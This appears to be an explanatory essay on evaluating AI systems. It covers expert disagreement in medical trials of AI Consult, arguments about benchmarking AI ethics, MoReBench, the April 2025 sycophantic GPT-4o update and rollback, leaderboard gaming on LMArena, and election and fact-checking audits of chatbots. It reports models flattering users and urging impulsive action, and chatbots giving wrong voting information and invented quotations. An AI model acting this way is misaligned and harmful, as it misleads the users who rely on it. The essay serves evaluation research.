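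Experts also disagree about what matters most. Di Pumpo, Villani and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge for infection prevention and control and antimicrobial resistance impact*, used three experts' ratings of 101 health messages. The experts' median agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.62, and it was highest for the quality of the information, at 0.74. Di Pumpo and colleagues argue that experts can legitimately give different weight to clarity, completeness or ethical acceptability, and that even perfect agreement would not make their ratings objective truth. This argument is weaker for factual criteria, such as whether a message gives the right dose, which can be checked in a reference book. Persuasiveness depends on the readers, so it would be better to test the message on them than to add more experts.

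The usual ways of handling disagreement between raters don't show why they disagreed. In Rwanda, for example, nobody recorded whether a rater who changed a score had noticed a mistake or just given in. An evaluator could instead have each rater read the other's reasons and then privately decide whether to change their own score. If both keep their scores, the evaluator should report both scores.

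*AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the urgency of medical cases, treats the level of agreement among physicians as information about the case. It counts the model's correct answers where physicians agree, and checks whether the model's uncertainty matches theirs where they are divided. This avoids penalising a model for choosing one of two defensible answers.

### Fewer errors on paper, similar outcomes for patients

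Expert ratings are usually a substitute for the outcomes people care about, such as whether patients get better. Two studies of AI Consult in Kenya make it possible to compare expert ratings with those outcomes.

In the first, Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians access to AI Consult between January and April 2025. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, although their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits from anonymised records, without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. The main results cover visits from March onwards, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool.

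The panel found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the AI group (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). Per 100 visits, that is between five and six fewer with a diagnostic error and about seven fewer with a treatment error. Pairs of raters agreed only slightly better than chance on whether a visit contained an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. This doesn't explain the result, because random mistakes by raters who don't know which group a record comes from tend to make a real difference look smaller. OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis, which is a reason to seek independent confirmation.

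The patients themselves reported little difference. About a week after the visit, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a gap that could easily be due to chance. More than 60% of patients did not respond to the follow-up call.

In a larger test of outcomes, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,347 of their patients for 14 days. They counted treatment as a failure if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

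After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the two groups were distributed differently across the clinics. For example, one clinic had 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's.

The two studies tested nearly the same tool, but the clinicians' circumstances differed more. Both studies used version 2 of AI Consult with GPT-4o, and Agweyu and colleagues call the earlier tool "almost identical". During the main period of the first study, Penda coached clinicians and showed them how their response to red warnings compared with their colleagues'. Before the coaching began, treatment errors had fallen by only 4%, a change within the margin of error. The trial added no incentives to use the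 tool. In a sample of 1,000 red warnings, clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%.

The trial also began four days after the first study ended. If the new assignment was independent of the old one, about half of the control group had just spent weeks using AI Consult. In the first study, clinicians with the tool learned to avoid mistakes before any warning appeared, so the control group may have kept some of the benefit.

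But differences between the studies can't fully explain the contrast, because it also appeared within the trial. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis or the treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high in the AI group.

Both results can be true, partly because the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. It was designed to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. If AI Consult reduced failures by 13%, the same relative reduction as for treatment errors in the first study, the rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%. Detecting that reliably would take roughly 130,000 patients, using the trial's own adjustment for similar outcomes among patients of the same clinician.

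Many errors also have no visible effect within two weeks. The figures from the first study imply that physicians saw a treatment error in more than half of the visits without AI Consult, yet only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Most of the trial's patients had infections or fevers, many of which clear up even after poor treatment. An unnecessary antibiotic may encourage resistant bacteria, and untreated high blood pressure may take years to cause a stroke. A two-week study would miss both harms, so the raters may have detected real problems that the outcome measure did not.

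Patients can even respond more favourably to worse care. In the first study, patients whose clinician gave them inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones (8% against 12%), perhaps because they had received the medicines they wanted.

The third possibility is that AI Consult improved the records more than the care. The raters saw only what clinicians had written, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes. In the first study, errors fell most in taking the patient's history, by 32%. Some clinicians may have asked more questions, while others may only have written down more of the answers. GPT-4.1, rating the same kind of records, found a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, well above the 13% that physicians found. Korom and colleagues suggest that Goodhart's law may apply, since a language model was also checking the notes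 as clinicians wrote them.

### Reading the notes and seeing the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors who had only read the notes with doctors who had also examined the patient. The study involved 21 health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A health worker saw each patient, wrote a care plan and then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic independently examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the two plans without being told which had been revised.

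The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said after 95% of visits that the feedback had helped them provide better care. But the physicians who had seen the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered that share by only 0.9 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Slightly fewer plans were missing medicines, but useless tests became more common.

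Academic physicians also reviewed the notes for 59 of these patients. They found errors in the revised plans 16 percentage points less often than in the originals, and they judged the revised plan less harmful 25 points more often than they did the original. For the same patients, the clinic's physicians favoured the revised plan 7 points less often than the original, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had picked cases in which the clinic's physicians saw serious harm or a large change, so these percentages do not describe patients in general. But both groups judged the same plans, so differences between patients cannot explain why they disagreed.

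Much of the difference seems to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more care. The academics expected more benefit from this extra care than the clinic's physicians did. The academics had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better, but the clinic's physicians had met the patients and may have known better who would keep taking the tablets.

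Laboratory tests provided a check that didn't depend on either group's opinion. The feedback led health workers to order fewer malaria tests that turned out to be unnecessary, but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. It did not significantly increase the number of cases they would have detected. For these three conditions, the results are consistent with the judgement of the physicians who saw the patients. They can't settle the dispute about blood pressure, because that would require following the patients for years.

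## Judging ethical questions

Some disputes would remain even after years of follow-up. Suppose a woman learns that she carries a gene that raises her risk of cancer, and she asks a chatbot whether to tell her sister, who has said she would rather not know. Doctors can estimate how likely the sister is to have the gene, but they have no test for whether her wish outweighs the chance of catching a cancer early, and thoughtful people may never agree about it.

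A chatbot's reasons matter as well as its verdict. Two chatbots might both advise the woman to tell her sister, one because screening could save the sister's life and the other because older siblings should always decide. Both would get the same score if only the verdict were scored, although the second chatbot will probably give bad advice in other cases.

Agreement is also weaker evidence in ethics than in medicine. If a hundred doctors independently see a tumour on a scan, there is probably a tumour. But a hundred people may agree on a moral question because they grew up with the same prejudice, and whole societies once accepted slavery. The majority view can also differ between countries, as Ayad and colleagues' ratings from 12 countries suggest.

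### The argument that ethics cannot be scored

LaCroix and Luccioni's *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that nobody can build a benchmark for whether an AI system is ethical. LaCroix's related paper, *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), contributes to this case.

1. A benchmark needs a well-defined task and a standard that makes some answers correct.
2. Ethics offers no agreed standard, because nobody has established which moral theory, if any, is right.
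3. Researchers therefore use people's verdicts as the answer key.
4. Those verdicts are facts about what people accept, and people can accept what is wrong.
5. A high score therefore shows that a system's choices are acceptable to the people surveyed, which is different from showing that they are ethical.

Their main target is the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Its dilemmas are based on the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In one version, you can save five people by diverting a runaway trolley towards one person. In another, you can save them only by pushing somebody off a bridge into its path. Philosophers compare such cases to work out why one action might be permissible and the other not, and did not design them as test questions with correct answers.

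An anti-realist, who believes there are no objective moral facts, could reply that public opinion is then the best standard available. LaCroix accepts this but considers it irrelevant, because researchers often present a measure of opinion as a measure of ethics. LaCroix and Luccioni prefer to talk about "values", a term that makes it natural to ask whose values a system follows.

The second premise is convincing for dilemmas, which philosophers construct to be hard, but less so for everyday cases. Followers of nearly every moral theory would agree that a chatbot should not help a carer empty a patient's bank account, so an evaluator can test for this without knowing which theory is right. LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that real situations vary too much for a benchmark to work, even if ethics had objective answers. But that difficulty affects benchmarks on any subject, and it makes a score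 incomplete rather than meaningless.

### Parts of moral judgement that can be scored

The argument is strongest against scoring verdicts, and some of its critics agree that verdicts are the wrong thing to score. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object to tests that mainly check whether a model matches human judgements. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) instead divide moral competence into five skills: noticing the morally relevant features of a situation, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching an overall judgement, and recognising what further information is needed. A good adviser using the last skill might ask whether the sister has children who could also carry the gene.

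In the first experiment, six models and a group of laypeople answered questions about 12 published moral scenarios. Another 590 people, also non-experts, assessed the answers by comparing them in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the laypeople on any of the five skills. Based on the fitted scores for noticing relevant features, assessors would prefer GPT-4o's answer to a layperson's about 58% of the time.

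The second experiment used 12 new stories with irrelevant details and less morally loaded language. Three of the six models did significantly worse than laypeople at noticing what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest deficit, with an implied preference rate of about 41%, down from 53% in the first experiment. The irrelevant details may not be the only cause of the decline, because models could have seen the first experiment's published scenarios in training but not the new ones. The laypeople had an advantage in both experiments, since the researchers chose the best of several lay answers to each story but used each model's first answer.

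Later results are mixed. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports that morally irrelevant changes changed the number of features that eight models listed but hardly changed the content of the lists. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) cite another study, in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%. Both findings could be true, because a model might list the same considerations each time but weigh them differently.

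Evaluators can also test consistency, which requires no human answer key. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) proposes a test of transitivity. If a model puts honesty above loyalty and loyalty above obedience, for example, it should also put honesty above obedience. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes examining the structure of a model's judgements before anyone decides which values it should have. Such tests can expose incoherence, but a model that always put one ethnic group's interests last would pass them.

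A model might also pass an ethical evaluation by imitation. A roadmap that Haas and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026 distinguishes moral performance (giving acceptable answers) from moral competence (giving them for morally appropriate reasons). *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* describes the roadmap's "facsimile problem", in which a model may reproduce the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists two further difficulties from the roadmap: many moral and non-moral considerations interact in a single case, and a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints.

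Evaluators can look for imitation with the kind of test that Chen and colleagues applied to LLM judges. The model's advice should change if the sister changes her mind and asks for the result, but not if only her name changes. Success on many unfamiliar cases would be hard to explain by the model repeating stock phrases, though it still would not show why the model answered as it did.

### Criteria written by moral philosophers

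*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) scores moral reasoning on a much larger scale. Fifty-three people with a doctorate or professional experience related to moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. Some scenarios are domestic, such as whether to eat an unappetising meal that a friend has cooked. In others, an AI agent must itself decide, for example, whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. As in HealthBench, the criteria have positive or negative weights and an LLM judge applies them.

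To check whether the criteria favoured particular conclusions, the researchers had experts write high-quality arguments for opposite courses of action in 30 scenarios. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, and the difference was not significant. An evaluator can therefore score reasoning without first deciding which verdict is correct, which weakens the first premise of the argument against scoring. But if good arguments by experts score only slightly above half, a middling score for a model doesn't show that it reasons badly.

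On average, 14 models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against one another. The criteria about harmful advice are probably easier to satisfy, because a response only has to leave such advice out.

Zhu and Lazar dispute the benchmark's pessimistic assessment of models. Under its instructions, each criterion should reflect what most good responses would include, but they thought many were too specific. They had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite the criteria that broke this rule, 44% of those they checked. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 out of 100. The wording of the criteria therefore affected scores more than the choice of model did, since the best and worst models were originally only 11.7 points apart.

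Zhu and Lazar conclude that models reason better than the original scores suggested. Scores rose after language models rewrote the criteria, but the rise alone is weak evidence for this conclusion, both because models did the rewriting and because the new criteria are broader and so easier to meet. Under the new criteria, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Either small models reason about ethics almost as well as large ones, or the new criteria are too easy to separate them.

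Better evidence comes from asking models to write the criteria themselves. Lists by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, whereas the same models' ordinary answers scored 68% to 72%. The models could evidently produce considerations that they left out of their ordinary answers. Zhu and Lazar point out that a good analysis doesn't have to mention everything, and acknowledge that the criteria can't be used to check whether a recommendation follows from the reasons given for it.

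### When a judge settles a contested word

Careful criteria can still contain words that people understand differently. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) describe how a language model applies a single meaning to a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the debate in which people would normally work out what it should mean. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library for books depicting "sex acts", which a new law prohibited. A plain "yes" or "no" hides the fact that some books, such as the Bible, are borderline cases.

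LLM judges that apply a rubric can also make ethical decisions that the developer doesn't see. OpenAI's rubric for political bias includes terms such as "legitimate viewpoints", which people from different political traditions interpret differently. If a rubric for wedding pictures forbids anything "demeaning", the judge has to decide whether a shabby hall demeans the family, but the developer sees only whether the picture passed.

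A definition can reduce vagueness by specifying that "harmful" includes emotional harm, but somebody still has to decide how much distress is enough. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which several models applied principles from Anthropic's constitution for its models. In 85% of scenarios, the models disagreed about what would benefit humanity. The experimenters wanted to reduce such disagreement by tightening the rules. Gur-Arieh and colleagues see it as a sign that reasonable people could disagree too. They would worry more if all the models agreed, because then nobody would notice that a choice had been made.

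Human raters also decide what vague terms mean without saying so, but one model may apply its interpretation to millions of cases, and a person who objects has nobody to argue with. Gur-Arieh and colleagues illustrate this risk with examples but don't measure how often it causes harm. One remedy they describe is to give a model several paraphrases of the same policy and refer a case to people when the verdicts conflict. This would catch many borderline cases, but not those in which the model interprets every paraphrase in the same questionable way.

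### Advice that people rate highly

Evaluators can avoid rubrics by asking people which advice they prefer, as Dillion, Mondal and colleagues did with GPT-4o in 2025. According to Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, participants rated its ethical advice above that of ordinary people for qualities such as trustworthiness and correctness. Participants also rated it above the advice of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes The Ethicist, a *New York Times* advice column. Meincke and colleagues caution that GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the columns.

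Their own pilot study used 20 dilemmas from the column that appeared after the release of the older GPT-4, and gave the model one of Appiah's replies as an example of style. The participants were 100 laypeople, 69 business students and 17 ethics experts, who were academics or clergy. None of them knew who had written which advice. Their usefulness ratings for Appiah's and GPT-4's advice did not differ significantly. When they had to choose, they preferred GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The experts preferred it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made such choices, so the true split could easily be even.

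In a larger experiment with 642 people, participants preferred Appiah's advice in 53.2% of choices when they knew the source and 46.3% when they did not. *A moral Turing test* similarly found that people agreed more with moral justifications they believed a human had written, regardless of who had written them.

These ratings show that many people find a model's advice useful and might follow it, but not that the advice is right. In an earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of university students. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* attributes that result to the model's style. Meincke and colleagues reduced this problem by matching Appiah's style, but ratings of usefulness can mislead in other ways. Cheng and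 colleagues' participants, for example, gave higher ratings to chatbots that made them less willing to apologise.

### Whether moral experts exist

If laypeople can mistake pleasing advice for good advice, an evaluator might turn to specialists. Philosophers practise drawing distinctions and finding contradictions, and they know objections that a newcomer would take years to think of. Arguments that experts wrote at low, medium and high quality received significantly different scores under the *MoReBench* criteria. This shows that the experts share a professional standard, but people with similar training wrote both the arguments and the criteria.

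In the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues, assessors rated philosophers' answers no better than laypeople's on any of the five skills. The assessors were laypeople themselves and may have missed subtle strengths. Only nine philosophers supplied answers, so the result is weak evidence about philosophers in general.

Disagreement among ethicists is a more serious objection. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early system that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. The system could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, so it could only approximate one person's opinions. Ethicists disagree about cases, principles and moral frameworks. Clinicians often disagree too, but they can sometimes check their opinions against what happens to patients.

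The case for relying on experts is therefore stronger when they assess reasoning than when they give verdicts. If an ethicist says that a chatbot's advice ignores the sister's children or contradicts its own premise, anyone can check the explanation. There is much less reason to defer to an ethicist who simply declares that the woman should tell her sister. Even a list of relevant considerations depends on who writes it, and 83% of the *MoReBench* experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada.

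### When a majority outvotes the people depicted

A broader panel adds points of view, but an evaluator can lose them when combining the ratings. Suppose 100 people rate a picture of a minority community, and 35 of them belong to that community.

| | Accept | Object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the community | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Everyone else | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| All raters | 70 | 30 | 100 |

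The majority label is "acceptable", although 30 of the 35 community members (86%) object. Reporting the distribution (70% accept, 30% object) is better than one label, but the figures would be the same if the objections were spread evenly across both groups. The evaluator therefore needs to publish the distribution for each group.

Giving the two groups equal weight would not change the verdict either, because the weighted share of objections would be half of 86%, or 43%. The community would need more than 58% of the total weight to reverse the verdict. With a typical small panel, the outcome would depend partly on luck. If the evaluator drew five of these 100 people at random, there would be about a 16% chance that most of them would object.

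*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides ratings that allow this kind of breakdown. The researchers had 123 Americans each rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. They excluded 19 raters whose work seemed careless, which left 104 ratings of every conversation. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar faults, and a single "yes" counted as an "unsafe" rating. Overall, just over 60% of ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

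The dataset keeps every rater's answers, along with their age group, gender and ethnicity, instead of reducing these ratings to one label. Other researchers can calculate the distribution of ratings for any of these groups, or draw small panels from the 104 raters to see how much a verdict depends on who is chosen.

The dataset also includes labels from safety specialists, which differed from the raters' majority view on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the specialist said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", while the reverse happened in only 4%. The specialists may have recognised dangers that others missed. But they wrote rating guidelines as part of their job, so they may have applied a stricter policy.

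Distributions of ratings have their own problems. The smallest ethnic group in DICES had 13 raters, so one person could shift its result by nearly eight percentage points. An evaluator who checks many small groups will also find some large differences by chance. Aroyo and colleagues note that it is hard to tell sincere disagreement from careless rating. Excluding raters who gave every conversation the same label helps, but one of them may have sincerely thought every conversation was unsafe.

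### How much weight affected people should have

A distribution alone isn't enough for a developer to decide whether to release the model. Somebody also has to make an ethical decision about how much the 30 objections count.

One argument for giving affected people more weight is that they bear the consequences. Another is that they know things others don't. Gur-Arieh and colleagues draw on the philosophers Sandra Harding and Donna Haraway, who hold that all knowledge comes from a particular position. In Harding's view, inquiry becomes more rigorous when it includes marginalised people, because they can expose assumptions that others take for granted. The 65 outsiders in the example might accept the picture only because they don't recognise an old insult.

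But being affected doesn't make a person right. Suppose a model generates a picture of a wedding between people of different castes, and most raters from the higher caste object to it. The picture depicts their group, but it also depicts couples in such marriages, and banning it would insult them. In the earlier example, five community members accepted the picture, and a rule that followed the community's majority would overrule them, just as the general majority overruled the other 30.

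How much weight a group's objection gets should depend on the question. Whether a picture demeans a community depends largely on what it means to that community, so an objection from 86% of its members is much better evidence than approval from outsiders. But neither caste should get to decide whether two people of different castes may appear as a married couple. The developer can't distinguish these cases using votes alone and has to ask the objectors for their reasons.

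## What the behaviour of released systems shows

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o because users approved of it, although some of its testers were uneasy, and withdrew it within days. Evidence about systems in real use also comes from public votes comparing models and from outsiders who send questions to live chatbots.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains in detail how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down usually means that something was wrong with the answer, but user feedback can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting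 sycophancy.

OpenAI ran several checks before the release. The new version did well on offline evaluations, which are sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their behaviour with that of other users. Judging by thumbs ratings, choices between paired answers and patterns of use, people seemed to like the new version. Experienced model designers also spent time talking to it, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

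OpenAI launched the update anyway and completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong with the model, which flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

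### What the testers noticed

People probably did like the new version, as the A/B test indicated, but Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattering advice suggest that users can prefer answers that make them behave worse. OpenAI had also used thumbs ratings to both train and test the model, so the test was unlikely to reveal a fault that the training had rewarded. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but it may not reveal harmful advice that users stay satisfied with, as somebody might a year after a chatbot advised them not to apologise to a friend.

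The testers deserve only limited credit. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy in its release process. An automatic count of endorsements, like the one in Cheng and colleagues' study, might also have caught the fault. The episode supports both paying more attention to testers and adding the missing metric, and it gives little reason to prefer one to the other.

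What happened in April 2025 also can't show how often testers raise false alarms. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, writes that odd-seeming models are common in AI development and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them. Suppose a company prepares 20 updates, two of them bad, and its testers feel uneasy about both. If they also feel uneasy about eight good updates, eight of their ten alarms are false, and acting on every alarm would hold up those eight updates. If they feel uneasy about only one good update, one of their three alarms is false. The events of April 2025 are compatible with either case.

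Lambert quotes Jeff Bezos's rule that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right. Checking how often this is true would require a record of many releases. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it could publish whether testers objected to each one and what happened afterwards.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to the release process, would sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and would announce even subtle updates.

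Its later documents describe a wider set of checks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has sections on deceptive interactions with users and on mental-health conversations with simulated users. According to OpenAI's *Safety Overview* for the same model, an alignment evaluation can now block a model even from use inside the company. But OpenAI lists this among its protections against harmful cyber actions, so it may have little to do with flattery. Outsiders can't easily tell how often testers' doubts have stopped a release since 2025, because unreleased versions usually leave no public trace.

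As part of its tests for invented facts, the card also reports how the model performs in cases that users had flagged. This is a sensible way to turn complaints into a test, but users flag only the errors they notice, and people who have just been told they are right have little reason to flag anything.

### Public votes between paired answers

Developers also pay attention to votes on public sites, the best known of which is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula, the same one that developers use to fit reward models, but on a different scale:

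P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' scores. If A leads by 100 points, the probability that a voter prefers A's answer is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%. The site fits the scores of all the models together, so it can rank models that voters have never compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that voters would prefer A's answer to C's 76% of the time.

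This prediction assumes that one number per model is enough. A 64% win rate for A over B could mean that every voter slightly favours A, or that 64% of voters always prefer A and the rest always prefer B. In the second case, the ranking doesn't show how divided the voters are. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study did disagree in this way, with some models ranking much higher in one region than overall.

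Votes on the site share a weakness with the thumbs ratings, because the person who rates the answer also wrote the prompt. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks this arrangement probably causes sycophancy and that researchers have studied it too little. If a user asks about a quarrel, a stranger rating the answer has less reason to enjoy reading that the user was right, but also knows less about what the user wanted.

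Companies can also choose what they enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study led by the research arm of the AI company Cohere, found that a few large developers could test many private versions on the site and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and chance shifted each score by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high. A 20-point lead means winning only 53% of votes, but it can move a model up several places where many models have similar scores.

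New votes after a release gradually correct a score that was only lucky, but not one that is high because the version suits the site's voters unusually well, since later voters have much the same tastes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also reported that training on data from the site greatly improved a model's results on similar prompts, and the large companies had far more of this data. Cohere's models compete on the site, so the researchers had an interest in the matter. Lambert notes that LMArena responded in several ways.

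Voters reward style, among other things. In 2024 the site's researchers added the length and formatting of answers to the formula, to estimate how a vote would go if both answers looked alike. If model A wins 64% of its votes against model B, and half of its 100-point lead comes from longer answers, it would be expected to win about 57% with length held equal. In the actual data, length mattered much more than headings, bold type or lists, and some small models with wordy answers fell in the ranking. The correction can go too far, since some answers are longer because they contain something useful.

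Public voting on text or pictures is better at showing what a large, self-selected group of people enjoys than at finding faults that few of them would recognise, such as a picture of a Tamil groom in the wrong coat.

### Testing chatbots before an election

Auditors who know the right answers can check a live system for specific faults. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI search results. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports on the first 151,872 answers. The researchers asked about voting rules and every candidate in 63 close races. They took most of their questions word for word from popular Google autocomplete searches, so the prompts resembled what voters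 type.

In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on some stated fact. A smaller share, 5.9%, could have led somebody to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step, so that figure is the better guide to harm. A third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The other four products averaged about 7%, if all seven supplied the same number of answers. Gardner does not give the sample size or a margin of error, so the difference between Claude and Copilot may be partly chance.

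The researchers also asked four of the questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. The chatbots refused, returned an error or gave no answer for 32% of the Spanish questions about voting, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. An audit that counted only false statements would miss these failures, which leave voters no better informed.

NPR reported the results in November 2026. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface (API), which lets programmers send requests to a model from their own software. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on Claude's website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

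A change to ChatGPT shows that the objection is serious. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the company added a service in October that supplies registration deadlines, polling places and other requirements, compiled with state and local election officials. Anyone testing the underlying model through the developer interface would probably have missed this addition and so overestimated the errors voters saw.

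Auditors have good reason to use the interface, because typing 150,000 questions into a website by hand is impractical. Other companies also build chatbots on the interface, and the people who use them may lack the safeguards too. Auditors could settle much of the dispute by sending a random sample of questions through both channels on the same day. With 300 answers from each channel and an error rate of about a third, the margin of error on the difference would be about eight percentage points, which is small enough to show whether a rate of one in three is largely an artefact of the interface.

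### Checking claims while they spread

In February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about false claims just before publishing articles on them. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model mistook an AI-generated picture of a broken aeroplane window for a real photograph. Full Fact did not say how many answers it had checked, so the 39 errors don't give an error rate. Fact-checkers had also thought these claims worth investigating, so they were presumably harder than most questions.

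OpenAI objected that the developer interface does not give the typical ChatGPT experience, and that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures themselves. The second objection matters because a model that can't open a link may guess what the post shows. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that the chatbot "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google entered them on the Gemini website. But Google ran this check after Full Fact had contacted it, when Full Fact's articles on the claims were probably already available for Gemini to find. The check therefore can't show what Gemini's users saw while the claims were new.

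Test results can depend heavily on when the test is run. When Full Fact's reporters repeated their questions after publication, all the models that had been wrong about the aeroplane window answered correctly. Some other answers were still wrong. Grok withdrew an invented quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor. The corrections helped readers but spoiled the questions for later tests. A chatbot that searches the web can find a published answer within days, so a better score on the old claims is weak evidence of how it will handle new ones.

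The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, has tested live chatbots on a larger scale. For its study *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, professional journalists in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers about the news in 14 languages and found a significant problem in almost half. The journalists were well qualified to notice a misleading summary, but they work for organisations that may lose readers to chatbots, which is a reason to have others re-rate a sample.

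### Repeating the questions

A single round of questions can miss an intermittent fault. If a chatbot answers a question wrongly one time in ten, one test will miss the error 90% of the time, while 70 independent daily tests would miss it less than 0.1% of the time. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers and data scientists asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. They scored the answers to 22 questions by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

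The results were better than those of the charity's other test. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions, such as those about voter ID and support for asylum seekers. But some answers presented old figures as current, or described rules that apply in only one of the UK's four nations as if they applied in all of them. A reader in Cardiff might get a fluent answer that is correct only in England, and a rater who didn't know the Welsh rules would probably give it full marks.

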